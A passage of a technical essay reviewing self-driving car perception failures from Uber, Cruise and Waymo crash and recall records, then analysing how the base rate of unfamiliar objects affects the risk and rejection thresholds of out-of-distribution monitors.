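| 5.6, first detection | 44.3 mph | 350 ft | 71 ft | 136 ft |
| 3.9, predicted path in the left lane | 44.8 mph | 243 ft | 73 ft | 138 ft |
| 2.6, first labelled a bicycle | 44.6 mph | about 158 ft | 72 ft | 137 ft |
| 1.2, emergency recognised | 43.2 mph | about 70 ft | 68 ft | 130 ft |

The NTSB gives the first two distances left. The other two are estimates from the logged speeds and may be several feet out.

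At 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV could still have stopped within Uber's limits without entering an emergency or triggering the one-second delay. The software needed only to predict that the object would continue across the road. Such a stop remained possible until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, full braking would have stopped the SUV almost exactly where the pedestrian was, with a margin smaller than the error in the estimate. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 19 mph, and the car's kinetic energy by about three-quarters. If the jerk limit had also applied, the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have achieved fairly little, and the larger loss was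 the time the software had spent predicting the wrong path.

An attentive driver would have had more time to react than the software allowed. By the formula, a driver who noticed the pedestrian at 243 feet, as the SUV came out of a bend, would have had about 2.6 seconds to react before full braking became necessary. The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds, which is close to the time to impact minus the SUV's stopping time. That subtraction gives a cautious limit because a car takes longer to reach the same point when it is braking.

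These calculations assume the car must stop completely, but a crossing pedestrian keeps moving, so a slower car may pass behind her. The SUV avoided the collision this way in most of Volvo's simulations. Uber also replayed the sensor data with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for jaywalking. According to Uber, the new software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The test shows that the sensors had gathered enough information for the car to brake earlier, but the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent.

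### Two Cruise crashes in 2023

When a manufacturer recalls a vehicle in the United States, it must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so a recall usually means they install new software. The filings are brief and give the company's own account of what went wrong.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, with two joined sections, in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives Cruise's explanation. The software perceived both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section was moving forward and the rear would follow, even though the bus was slowing. Cruise told The Robot Report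 that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

Cruise's car recognised the bus but misjudged its motion. Uber's software had discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, whereas Cruise's software relied too long on its last data about the front of the bus. A monitor that checks labels would have accepted both the bus and the truck towed backwards. Cruise installed new software on all 300 affected systems two days later.

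A more serious crash followed on 2 October. A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard and moved to the right but still hit them. After a collision, a Cruise car could stay where it was or pull over, depending partly on where the impact occurred. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software wrongly classified this as a collision from the side. The car therefore pulled over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

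Cruise's software recognised that a collision had happened but got its type wrong. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, much like the fallback after a monitor rejects an input, but the software chose it based on another perception error. Cruise suspended its driverless service on 26 October. Its recall covered 950 systems.

### Poles, gates and chains

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that such a collision required four conditions at once:

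- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the filing, but the name suggests that it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do. Such an estimate is useful because a car should not brake hard for a plastic bag. The perception system detected the pole but gave it the wrong score. A car could label an object correctly and still drive into it if the damage score were wrong. Waymo updated the software and maps for 672 vehicles.

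The causes of collisions with gates and chains are harder to determine. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 systems and lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded" (ADS stands for automated driving system). That could mean a thin chain that the sensors barely registered, a gate that the software misclassified as harmless, or late braking after a correct detection. Each would need a different remedy, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to tell how many of the 16 collisions each one caused.

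Waymo had identified such barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. The improved software reached the whole fleet only in late December, about two weeks after the last collision on the list.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses, then drove on while the signals were still active. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature meant to keep Waymo cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what others would do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

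The system had recognised the school bus and at first responded correctly. It then misjudged the situation, and a rule about not blocking other vehicles overrode the rule about staying stopped. The same software update put the flaw in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and said it had corrected all the affected cars by 17 November 2025.

Incidents continued after that date. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different kind of failure in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a prompt asking a human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

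Austin's school district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, according to a letter described by The Robot Report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had declared the remedy complete. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then went on while a student was crossing the street.

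Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The later changes may have worked, but citations are an incomplete measure because police do not issue one every time a car passes a bus. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the remedy, so attributing them all to the original defect would be premature.

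### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a defect in 3,791 systems, which could slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Of all the recalls, this is the clearest case of correct recognition followed by a wrong response, and a better flood detector would have made no difference unless Waymo had also changed that response.

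Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain while it worked on a final remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely, which reduced how often they encountered flooding.

In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones after they, in the company's words, "did not recognize and drove past" signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to giving other freeway hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The April events look like recognition failures, but the filing does not establish whether the system missed the closure in May or detected it and gave priority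 to another hazard.

As a remedy, Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when the system detected that they might be in one, without waiting for confirmation. By the end of June, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software.

The problem returned in the autumn. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, saying that three of its cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Waymo said that it knew of no collisions or injuries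 connected with the closed lanes and was still developing a remedy. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, the same number as in the earlier freeway filing.

### Which of these were out-of-distribution failures?

The table sorts the cases by what the system registered and what went wrong afterwards.

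| Case | Did the system recognise the thing? | What went wrong | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian with bicycle (2018) | Detected her, but never as a pedestrian | Wrong labels, then wrong predicted paths | One death |
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | Yes | Misjudged its motion | One collision |
| Cruise, pedestrian on the ground (2023) | Registered a collision, but of the wrong type | Chose a harmful response | Car dragged the pedestrian |
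| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | Yes, as an object | Misjudged its importance | One collision, no injuries |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2025) | Unclear | Faulty detection or faulty response | 16 collisions, no injuries |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Yes | Misjudged whether the car was in the way, then drove on | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Waymo, flooded lanes (2026) | Yes | Slowed without stopping | None reported |
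| Waymo, freeway construction (2026) | Not the ramp signs; otherwise unclear | Missed the closure or gave it too little priority | None reported |

The recall filings don't describe the training data, so we can't tell whether any of these was an out-of-distribution (OOD) failure. The companies say that their systems perceived or detected the articulated bus, the school buses and the flooded road. The utility pole was also registered, since the system gave it a damage score. None of these four cases resembles the deer that a model cannot classify. The prediction model behind the bus collision may have been trained on few buses whose rear section hid the front, which would make the scene unfamiliar to that model, but Cruise doesn't say so.

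The cases involving gates, chains and construction zones are the most likely examples of missed unfamiliar inputs, since recognition may have failed in them. But the filings could also describe an ordinary misclassification of a familiar object, or a map that did not show the closure. The flooded road case may not involve an accepted perception error, because the car had correct information about the danger.

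In Tempe, the software had a "pedestrian" class, so the woman was not a novel-class input. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have been rare in Uber's training data. The NTSB reports do not establish whether this was the case, and they identify problems with the design of path prediction as well as with the labels.

These cases are good evidence that wrong perception outputs reach the planner and can lead to injury or death, but weak evidence of how often novel classes are the cause. The sample is also biased, because a recall usually begins with a crash, a citation or a regulator's question. If a car labels an unknown animal a parked vehicle and passes it safely, there is no public record of the error.

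### The crash rates of whole fleets

A list of failures needs a comparison with human drivers, who also miss pedestrians and pass stopped school buses. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) carried the statement, and The Robot Report attributed it to Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer. The figure is Waymo's own, and in the statement Waymo gave no number of crashes or miles and didn't explain how it chose the human drivers.

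The missing counts matter because injury crashes are rare. As an invented example, suppose a fleet had three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 36, a twelvefold difference. With only three crashes, the usual 95% interval for counts puts the fleet's long-run average over that distance anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true advantage could be as small as fourfold or as large as almost sixtyfold. Even a fourfold advantage would be a substantial improvement, so the uncertainty is no reason to dismiss Waymo's claim.

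Waymo's recalls are compatible with the claim because a fleet can have few pedestrian injuries and still repeat a dangerous manoeuvre that has not yet hurt anyone. According to the filings, nobody was injured in the collisions with the pole, gates and chains, and passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. Claims Journal reports that in January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation separate from these recalls, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

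The comparison with human drivers can also favour the robotaxi in a single incident. The NTSB counted six vehicles that drove past the school bus in Austin on 12 January. Only one was a Waymo, and it had been the first vehicle to stop.

A flawed software release can affect every car that receives it, whereas a careless driver affects only one car at a time. Seven Waymo cars, for example, entered closed lanes on the same day. Corrections spread just as widely, and Waymo installed its first school-bus fix across the fleet in less than two weeks. A crash rate averaged over several years would combine releases that had a particular flaw with releases that did not.

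Uber's record before Tempe shows that a crash history may reveal little about a rare failure. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two. In one, it hit a bent post at the edge of a bicycle lane, and in the other, it hit a parked car after the operator swerved to avoid oncoming traffic. The list of incidents did not reveal that the software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

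## How the share of unfamiliar inputs changes the risk

An engineer may have to decide whether to work next on animals the model has never seen or on cyclists it sometimes mistakes for pedestrians. The decision depends on how often each kind of error gets past the monitor, how much harm it then does, and the base rate, π, which is the share of inputs that are out-of-distribution (OOD). Crash reports and recall filings are little help in making this decision.

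### Expected harm in three terms

Harm can arise in three ways. The monitor may accept a familiar input that the model got wrong, it may accept an OOD input, or it may reject an input and make the car slow down or stop. Adding these up gives the expected harm, or risk, per input:

R = (1 − π) · e · H_F + π · m · H_O + ρ · C

- e is the share of familiar inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
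- m is the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts.
- ρ is the share of all inputs that the monitor rejects.
- H_F and H_O are the average harm from an accepted familiar error and from an accepted OOD input.
- C is the average cost of a rejection.

The averages include harmless cases, such as a van labelled as a truck or a pedestrian in the rain whom the model labels correctly. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) adds up the losses in much the same way, but lets the loss from rejecting a familiar input differ from the loss from rejecting an OOD one. This makes sense for a car, since braking for a real deer is more useful than braking for nothing. Using a single C for both keeps the arithmetic short.

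Selective classification with OOD detection (SCOD) is the task of keeping both kinds of accepted error low. The classifier is "selective" because it may withhold an answer. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) explain in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* that a classifier in real use is likely to meet both OOD inputs and familiar ones that are hard to label. Li and colleagues count each accepted OOD input and each accepted familiar error as one failure. This sets H_F equal to H_O and assigns no penalty to rejections, so mislabelling a deer counts the same as mislabelling a van.

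### A million objects

The following numbers are illustrative. A car encounters 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are novel, so π is 1 in 10,000. The monitor accepts 5 of the novel objects and rejects 1% of the familiar ones. The model mislabels 0.5% of the familiar objects, and the monitor catches 60% of those errors. The last column repeats the calculation with ten times as many novel objects and the same error rates.

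| | 100 novel objects | 1,000 novel objects |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, accepted | 5 | 50 |
| Novel, rejected | 95 | 950 |
| Familiar, mislabelled and accepted | 2,000 | 1,998 |
| Familiar, mislabelled and rejected | 3,000 | 2,997 |
| Familiar, labelled correctly but rejected | 6,999 | 6,993 |
| All rejections | 10,094 | 10,940 |
| Novel objects as a share of rejections | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of rejections | 31% | 36% |

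With 100 novel objects, fewer than 1% of the monitor's rejections are of novel objects, but about 31% are of objects that the model got wrong. An evaluation that sorted inputs only by familiarity would count all 9,999 rejections of familiar objects as mistakes, although 3,000 of them stopped a wrong label.

Among the accepted errors, some 2,000 involve familiar objects and 5 involve novel ones. Novel objects therefore contribute more harm than familiar errors only if each does over 400 times as much harm on average. With ten times as many novel objects, the figure falls to 40. In general, novel objects contribute more when

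H_O / H_F > (1 − π) · e / (π · m).

The factor of 400 compares the average harm per error, so it can be large simply because most familiar errors are harmless. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the accepted familiar errors changes what the car does, while all five accepted novel objects do. That leaves 20 familiar errors against 5 novel objects, and a novel object needs to be only four times as harmful as one of those 20 errors for the total harm to be equal. An engineer would have to know which wrong labels affect the planner before using the 2,000 familiar errors as an argument for ignoring novel objects.

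Improving the monitor to catch every novel object would remove 5 accepted errors, while raising the share of familiar errors it catches from 60% to 61% would remove 50. At this base rate, the second change prevents more harm unless a missed novel object does more than ten times as much harm as a missed familiar error.

Adding up all three terms requires a common unit of harm. This example assigns 1 unit to a rejection, 10 to an accepted familiar error and 1,000 to an accepted novel object. These values are also invented.

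| π, per object | Familiar errors accepted | Novel objects accepted | Rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 35,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 10,900 | 80,900 |

Familiar errors are the largest term in the first row, and novel objects are the largest in the second, even though both rows use the same model and monitor. Without a monitor, the totals would be about 150,000 and 1,050,000.

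The harm the monitor prevents is split differently between novel objects and familiar errors than the harm that remains. In the first row, rejecting 95 novel objects prevents 95,000 units of harm and catching 3,000 familiar errors prevents 30,000, so novel objects account for about three-quarters of the harm prevented but fewer than 1% of rejections. These figures assume that the fallback always works and does 1 unit of harm each time. A fallback that sometimes does serious harm, as pulling over after the collision did in the Cruise crash of October 2023, would do much more harm on average.

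Holding the miss rate at 5% while π rises is another simplification, because a road with ten times as many novel objects may also have different kinds. Tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues showed that the miss rate can change sharply from one collection of unfamiliar inputs to another.

### Good test results and rare objects

The share of rejections that concern novel objects is a kind of precision, the proportion of a detector's alarms that are genuine. If the monitor rejects a share f of familiar inputs, Bayes' rule gives

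precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If the monitor in the example misses 5% of novel objects (m) and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones (f), its precision is 99% when half of the test objects are novel, but only 0.9% on a road where 1 object in 10,000 is novel.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured, outside driving, how a detector's precision fell when genuine cases were rarer. Its precision was 100% and 91% on two collections in which all or most of the items were genuine cases. On a third collection, where only 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%, while Bayes' rule, using the third collection's share of genuine cases, had predicted 17.7%.

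It is easy to make the same mistake with tests of OOD detectors. Franc and colleagues note that the standard image collections they used contain an unrealistically large share of OOD images, sometimes more than half, and they chose measures that don't depend on this share. Narasimhan and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and OOD images in their main tests. Including many OOD images is useful for measuring the miss rate, because a handful would give a very uncertain result. But the precision measured in such a test is almost no help in predicting what share of a car's stops will be justified.

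The precision of acceptances, which is the share of accepted objects that are familiar, has the opposite problem. In the first column of the million-object table, it is 99.9995%, and it would stay above 99.98% even if the monitor accepted every novel object. Requiring 99.9% precision would therefore place no real limit on missed novel objects.

### When to reject a single input

The risk formula describes a monitor that already exists. It also leads to the best possible rule for deciding whether to accept an input x. Three quantities matter:

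- p_I(x) and p_O(x) are the probabilities of seeing x among familiar and among OOD inputs. For continuous inputs such as images, they are probability densities.
- g(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x) is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means that x is ten times as probable among OOD inputs as among familiar ones.
- q(x) is the chance that the model's label is wrong if x is a familiar input.

Accepting x contributes this much to the risk:

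(1 − π) · p_I(x) · q(x) · H_F + π · p_O(x) · H_O.

Rejecting x contributes

[(1 − π) · p_I(x) + π · p_O(x)] · C.

The total risk is the sum of these contributions over all inputs, so choosing the smaller one for every x makes the total as small as possible. The monitor should reject x when accepting it costs more. Dividing both sides by (1 − π) · p_I(x) and collecting the terms gives the optimal rejection rule: reject x when

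q(x) · H_F + (H_O − C) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > C.

The first term is the expected harm from a wrong label if the object is familiar. The second term adds the risk that the object is OOD, which grows with the evidence that this input is OOD, g(x), and with the overall odds of an OOD input, π/(1 − π). If x could never occur among familiar inputs, g(x) is infinite and the monitor should reject x, provided that accepting an OOD input does more harm than rejecting one.

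Franc and colleagues prove this rule in a form that also covers unequal rejection costs. Narasimhan and colleagues prove one of the same shape: reject x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · q(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

Here π enters through the constants. c_in is proportional to (1 − π) · C, and c_out to π · (H_O − C). With the costs of 1, 10 and 1,000 from the example, c_out is about 0.009 when π is 1 in 10,000 and about 0.083 when π is 1 in 1,000. An engineer who kept the same constants on both roads would apply the wrong rule on at least one of them.

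### Chow's rule and the likelihood ratio

If the car never encounters an OOD input, π is zero, and so is the second term. The monitor then rejects x when q(x) > C / H_F. This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. With a rejection cost of C = 1 and a familiar-error cost of H_F = 10, the monitor rejects any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

It is hard to say in numbers how much worse an injury is than a delay. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that developers can set a rejection rule without such a number. They can accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate below a limit, or minimise the error rate while accepting at least, say, 99% of inputs. Both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss from accepting the model's answer. Developers still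 have to weigh safety against delay when they set the limit.

If the model never mislabelled a familiar input, q(x) would be zero and only the second term would remain. The monitor would then reject x when

g(x) > C/(H_O − C) · (1 − π)/π.

This is likelihood-ratio rejection, the ideal rule for pure OOD detection.

A three-class model labelled the deer a car with a probability of 93.6%. If the softmax probability is a fair estimate for familiar objects, q(x) is 6.4% and the expected harm from a wrong label is 0.64. Chow's rule accepts the deer because 0.64 is less than the rejection cost of 1. The full rule adds a second term, and rejects the deer if that term is more than 0.36. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this happens when the likelihood ratio is above 3.6. For an object with no chance of a wrong familiar label, the ratio would have to be above about 10.

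*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that thresholding the top softmax probability is the best way to separate right from wrong answers if that probability equals the true chance of being right. The paper adds that modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, meaning their probabilities don't match how often they are right.

A classifier's top probability can fail to reveal an unknown class even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated on familiar objects. Narasimhan and colleagues show this with an input that is equally likely to belong to each known class. Suppose a classifier knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians. One object has a 1% chance of being a deer and a 33% chance of being each known class. Another has a 97% chance of being a deer and a 1% chance of being each known class. A perfect classifier leaves out the deer and rescales the other probabilities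 to total 100%. Both objects then get one-third for each known class, so no threshold on the top probability can accept the first and reject the second.

Franc and colleagues tested the two parts of the rule on artificial data for which they knew all the probabilities. Each monitor had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. With the likelihood ratio alone, the error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 15.7%. Combining the ratio with the chance of a wrong label, in the best proportion, reduced it to 13.3%. A monitor that used only the chance of a wrong label could not meet both limits.

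In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) ran a larger experiment using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and images of classes that the model did not know. They averaged the error rate on accepted familiar images with the miss rate, then averaged the result over all possible acceptance rates for familiar images. The final average was 17.5% with the softmax score alone, 14.1% with an estimated likelihood ratio alone, and 6.1% with the two combined. However, they estimated the ratio using labelled samples from the same unfamiliar collection, which they acknowledge would be impossible in practice. They also prove that no method can learn a near-optimal rule for every possible distribution from familiar data alone.

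### How the threshold moves

Suppose again that accepting a novel object costs 1,000 times as much as a rejection. If the model's familiar labels are certain, the likelihood ratio needed to reject an object depends on π as follows:

| π, per object | Likelihood ratio needed to reject |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 |

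When 1 in 10,000 objects is novel, the monitor should accept an object that looks five times as typical of novel objects as of familiar ones, but at 1 in 1,000 it should reject the same object. At 1 in 100 it should reject even objects that look somewhat more typical of familiar objects than of novel ones, because novel objects are so common and accepting one is so harmful.

In every row, the monitor rejects an object once its chance of being novel exceeds 1 in 1,000. This chance depends on both the base rate and the likelihood ratio, so where novel objects are rarer, rejecting an object takes stronger evidence from the image.

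A threshold that is right for a city may therefore be too lenient for a country road where animals are common. A car could adjust the threshold by location, time of day or season, but only if someone had estimated π for each. If π is 1 in 1,000 and the engineers assume 1 in 10,000, the monitor will wrongly accept objects with likelihood ratios between 1 and 10. If they overestimate π, it will reject objects unnecessarily.

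An error in the harm estimate has almost the same effect as an error in π, because the rule depends on the product of π/(1 − π) and H_O − C. Overestimating the harm tenfold can roughly cancel a tenfold underestimate of π, so an engineer can't conclude that either estimate was right just because the monitor works well.

### A rule that leaves π out

The 2024 paper by Franc and colleagues appears to contradict all this, because its definition of SCOD does not contain π. They point out that the share of OOD inputs is unknown in practice and often changes, and they count independence from it as an advantage. Their monitor must accept at least a chosen share t of familiar inputs. Among the monitors that do, the best one minimises

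(1 − α) · (error rate on accepted familiar inputs) + α · m,

where α is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen by the user. The resulting rule again uses a weighted sum of two parts. With a loss of 1 for each wrong label, it rejects x when

q(x) + αt/(1 − α) · g(x)

is above a threshold, which the developer sets so that the monitor accepts the share t of familiar inputs.

This definition does not require π because each rate describes only one kind of input. A developer can measure the acceptance rate and the error rate on a collection of familiar inputs, and the miss rate on a collection of OOD inputs, whatever the size of either collection. Franc and colleagues had recommended this approach in 2023 for cases where π is unknown, and offered another version, with a limit on precision, for cases where it is known.

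The approach does not account for the rise in the monitor's expected harm from 35,100 to 80,900 between the two columns of the million-object table. With α set to one half, the monitor scores about 2.6% in both columns because its error rates are the same.

The share of unfamiliar inputs matters when a developer chooses between two settings of the monitor. Suppose the stricter setting rejects 3% of familiar objects instead of 1% and misses 1% of novel objects instead of 5%. For simplicity, assume both settings accept the same number of misclassified familiar objects.

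| | Total harm at π = 1 in 10,000 | Total harm at π = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 35,100 | 80,900 |
| Stricter setting | 51,100 | 60,900 |

The original setting is better when novel objects are rare (π below about 1 in 2,000), and the stricter one is better when they are more common. Under the definition without π, a developer who requires the system to accept 99% of familiar objects gets the original setting. One who requires only 97% gets the stricter setting, which scores 0.6% against the original's 2.6%. Each setting is optimal for its requirement whatever the value of π, but the choice between requiring 99% and 97% depends on π and the costs.

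The weight α involves a similar hidden judgement. Franc and colleagues set it to one half in their main experiments. With a required acceptance rate of 99%, this gives the likelihood ratio the same weight as it would have in the cost-based rule if accepting an OOD input were about 10,000 times as harmful as a familiar error when π is 1 in 10,000, or about 1,000 times as harmful when π is 1 in 1,000. One half is a reasonable neutral value for comparing methods on test images, but a car's developer would need a reason for choosing it.

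Narasimhan and colleagues prefer to limit the share of all inputs that the monitor rejects because they consider this more intuitive for practitioners to control. Such a limit suits a company whose remote assistants can answer only so many requests. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, applying the limit to all inputs or only to familiar ones makes little practical difference. If unfamiliar inputs suddenly become common, a fixed limit on all rejections becomes dangerous. For example, if the limit is 1% of all objects and 10% of objects are unfamiliar, the monitor must accept at least nine out of ten unfamiliar objects, even if it recognizes every one as unfamiliar.

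Heng and Soh base their approach on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, among all tests that wrongly reject the same share of one group, a test based on the likelihood ratio wrongly accepts the smallest share of the other. If the groups are familiar and OOD inputs, the best ranking doesn't depend on π. Heng and Soh instead compare inputs the model gets right with inputs it gets wrong, which is closer to what a car needs. The make-up of the second group then depends on π. Novel objects account for 2% of the model's wrong answers in the first column of the million-object table and 17% in the second. A monitor tuned to find wrong answers on the first road may therefore rank inputs in the wrong order on the second.

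Developers can thus compare OOD detectors at fixed error rates, and publish the results for others to use, without knowing π, but they need π to convert those rates into harm per mile. If the car in the example meets 100 objects per mile, the detector at its original setting accepts one novel object every 2,000 miles when π is 1 in 10,000, and one every 200 miles when π is 1 in 1,000.

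## How often a car meets something unfamiliar

The base rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 in the worked examples were invented. Real rates are hard to find, partly because companies keep most of their fleet data private. What to measure is also unclear, because π depends on the unit of counting, the model's training data, the place and the season.

### One mattress, four base rates

Suppose a car drives 1,000 miles at an average of 25 mph, which takes 40 hours, and passes 100,000 objects. One of them is a mattress in the road, a kind of object missing from the training data of the car's perception model. The car's front camera takes 10 frames a second. The mattress stays in view for 20 seconds and fills 1% of the image on average during that time.

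| Unit | Total | Unfamiliar | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mile | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Frame | 1,440,000 | 200 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Object | 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Pixel | 1,440,000 full frames | 2 full frames' worth | 1 in 720,000 |

All four figures describe the same drive. An engineer who multiplied the rate per frame by the harm per object would overestimate the risk from novel objects by a factor of about 14.

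The 200 frames are also a poor substitute for 200 separate encounters, because the view barely changes from one frame to the next. A monitor that accepts the mattress once will probably accept it again. A miss rate of 5% per frame could mean that the monitor misses each unfamiliar object in one frame out of 20, which a tracker can usually smooth over, or that it misses one object in 20 in every frame.

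### Rare for whom?

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. He gives heavy parkas in summer and ice cream trucks in winter as examples. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. His definition is wider than "out-of-distribution" (OOD) because it includes every mistake not caused by faulty equipment, even mistakes on inputs that most researchers would call familiar.

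Datasets of rare driving scenes follow the same logic, but they set very different limits. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 driving datasets and found terms that seldom appeared in their descriptions, including "police officer", "ship" and "geese". A model trained on this collection would have few examples of police officers to learn from, even though they are not rare in cities.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks kinds of scene by how often they occur in nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and treats those beyond the most common 80% as the "long tail". Night driving counts as long-tail because 88% of the scenes are in daylight. By that standard, darkness alone makes 12% of the scenes unusual, about 400 times the share Waymo's researchers found using a stricter definition.

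### What the public figures count

Waymo's figure comes from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 4,021 short clips for testing end-to-end driving models. The researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs using rules for categories such as construction zones, cut-ins and foreign objects, and found 6,888 miles (0.1%) that matched. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these results, leaving 0.03% of the total, or roughly 1 mile in 3,000.

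This is a share of miles, so converting it into a number of events takes another assumption. If each selected mile counts as one event, a car meets one about every 3,000 miles. If the share includes only the distance driven during events, and each event lasts 20 seconds at 25 mph, a car meets one about every 430 miles.

Neither number is π. Most of the categories concern difficult traffic, such as a complicated intersection full of cars and pedestrians, which are familiar classes to the model. Only the foreign objects, which include animals and furniture, come close to the novel classes that a closed-set model has no label for. The search also relied on labels that Waymo's software generated automatically, so it may have missed some objects that the software failed to detect or mislabelled. Because the researchers picked the clips for being unusual, the mix of scenes in the finished dataset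 doesn't show how often such scenes occur.

Road debris has a longer record, although it describes human drivers. The AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that from 2018 to 2023, debris played a part in 319,724 crashes in the United States, or about 53,000 a year, and in 433 deaths. Researchers read 901 Michigan police reports to find how often crashes that might have involved debris actually did, then applied the proportions to national databases. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so there is about one debris crash per 60 million miles.

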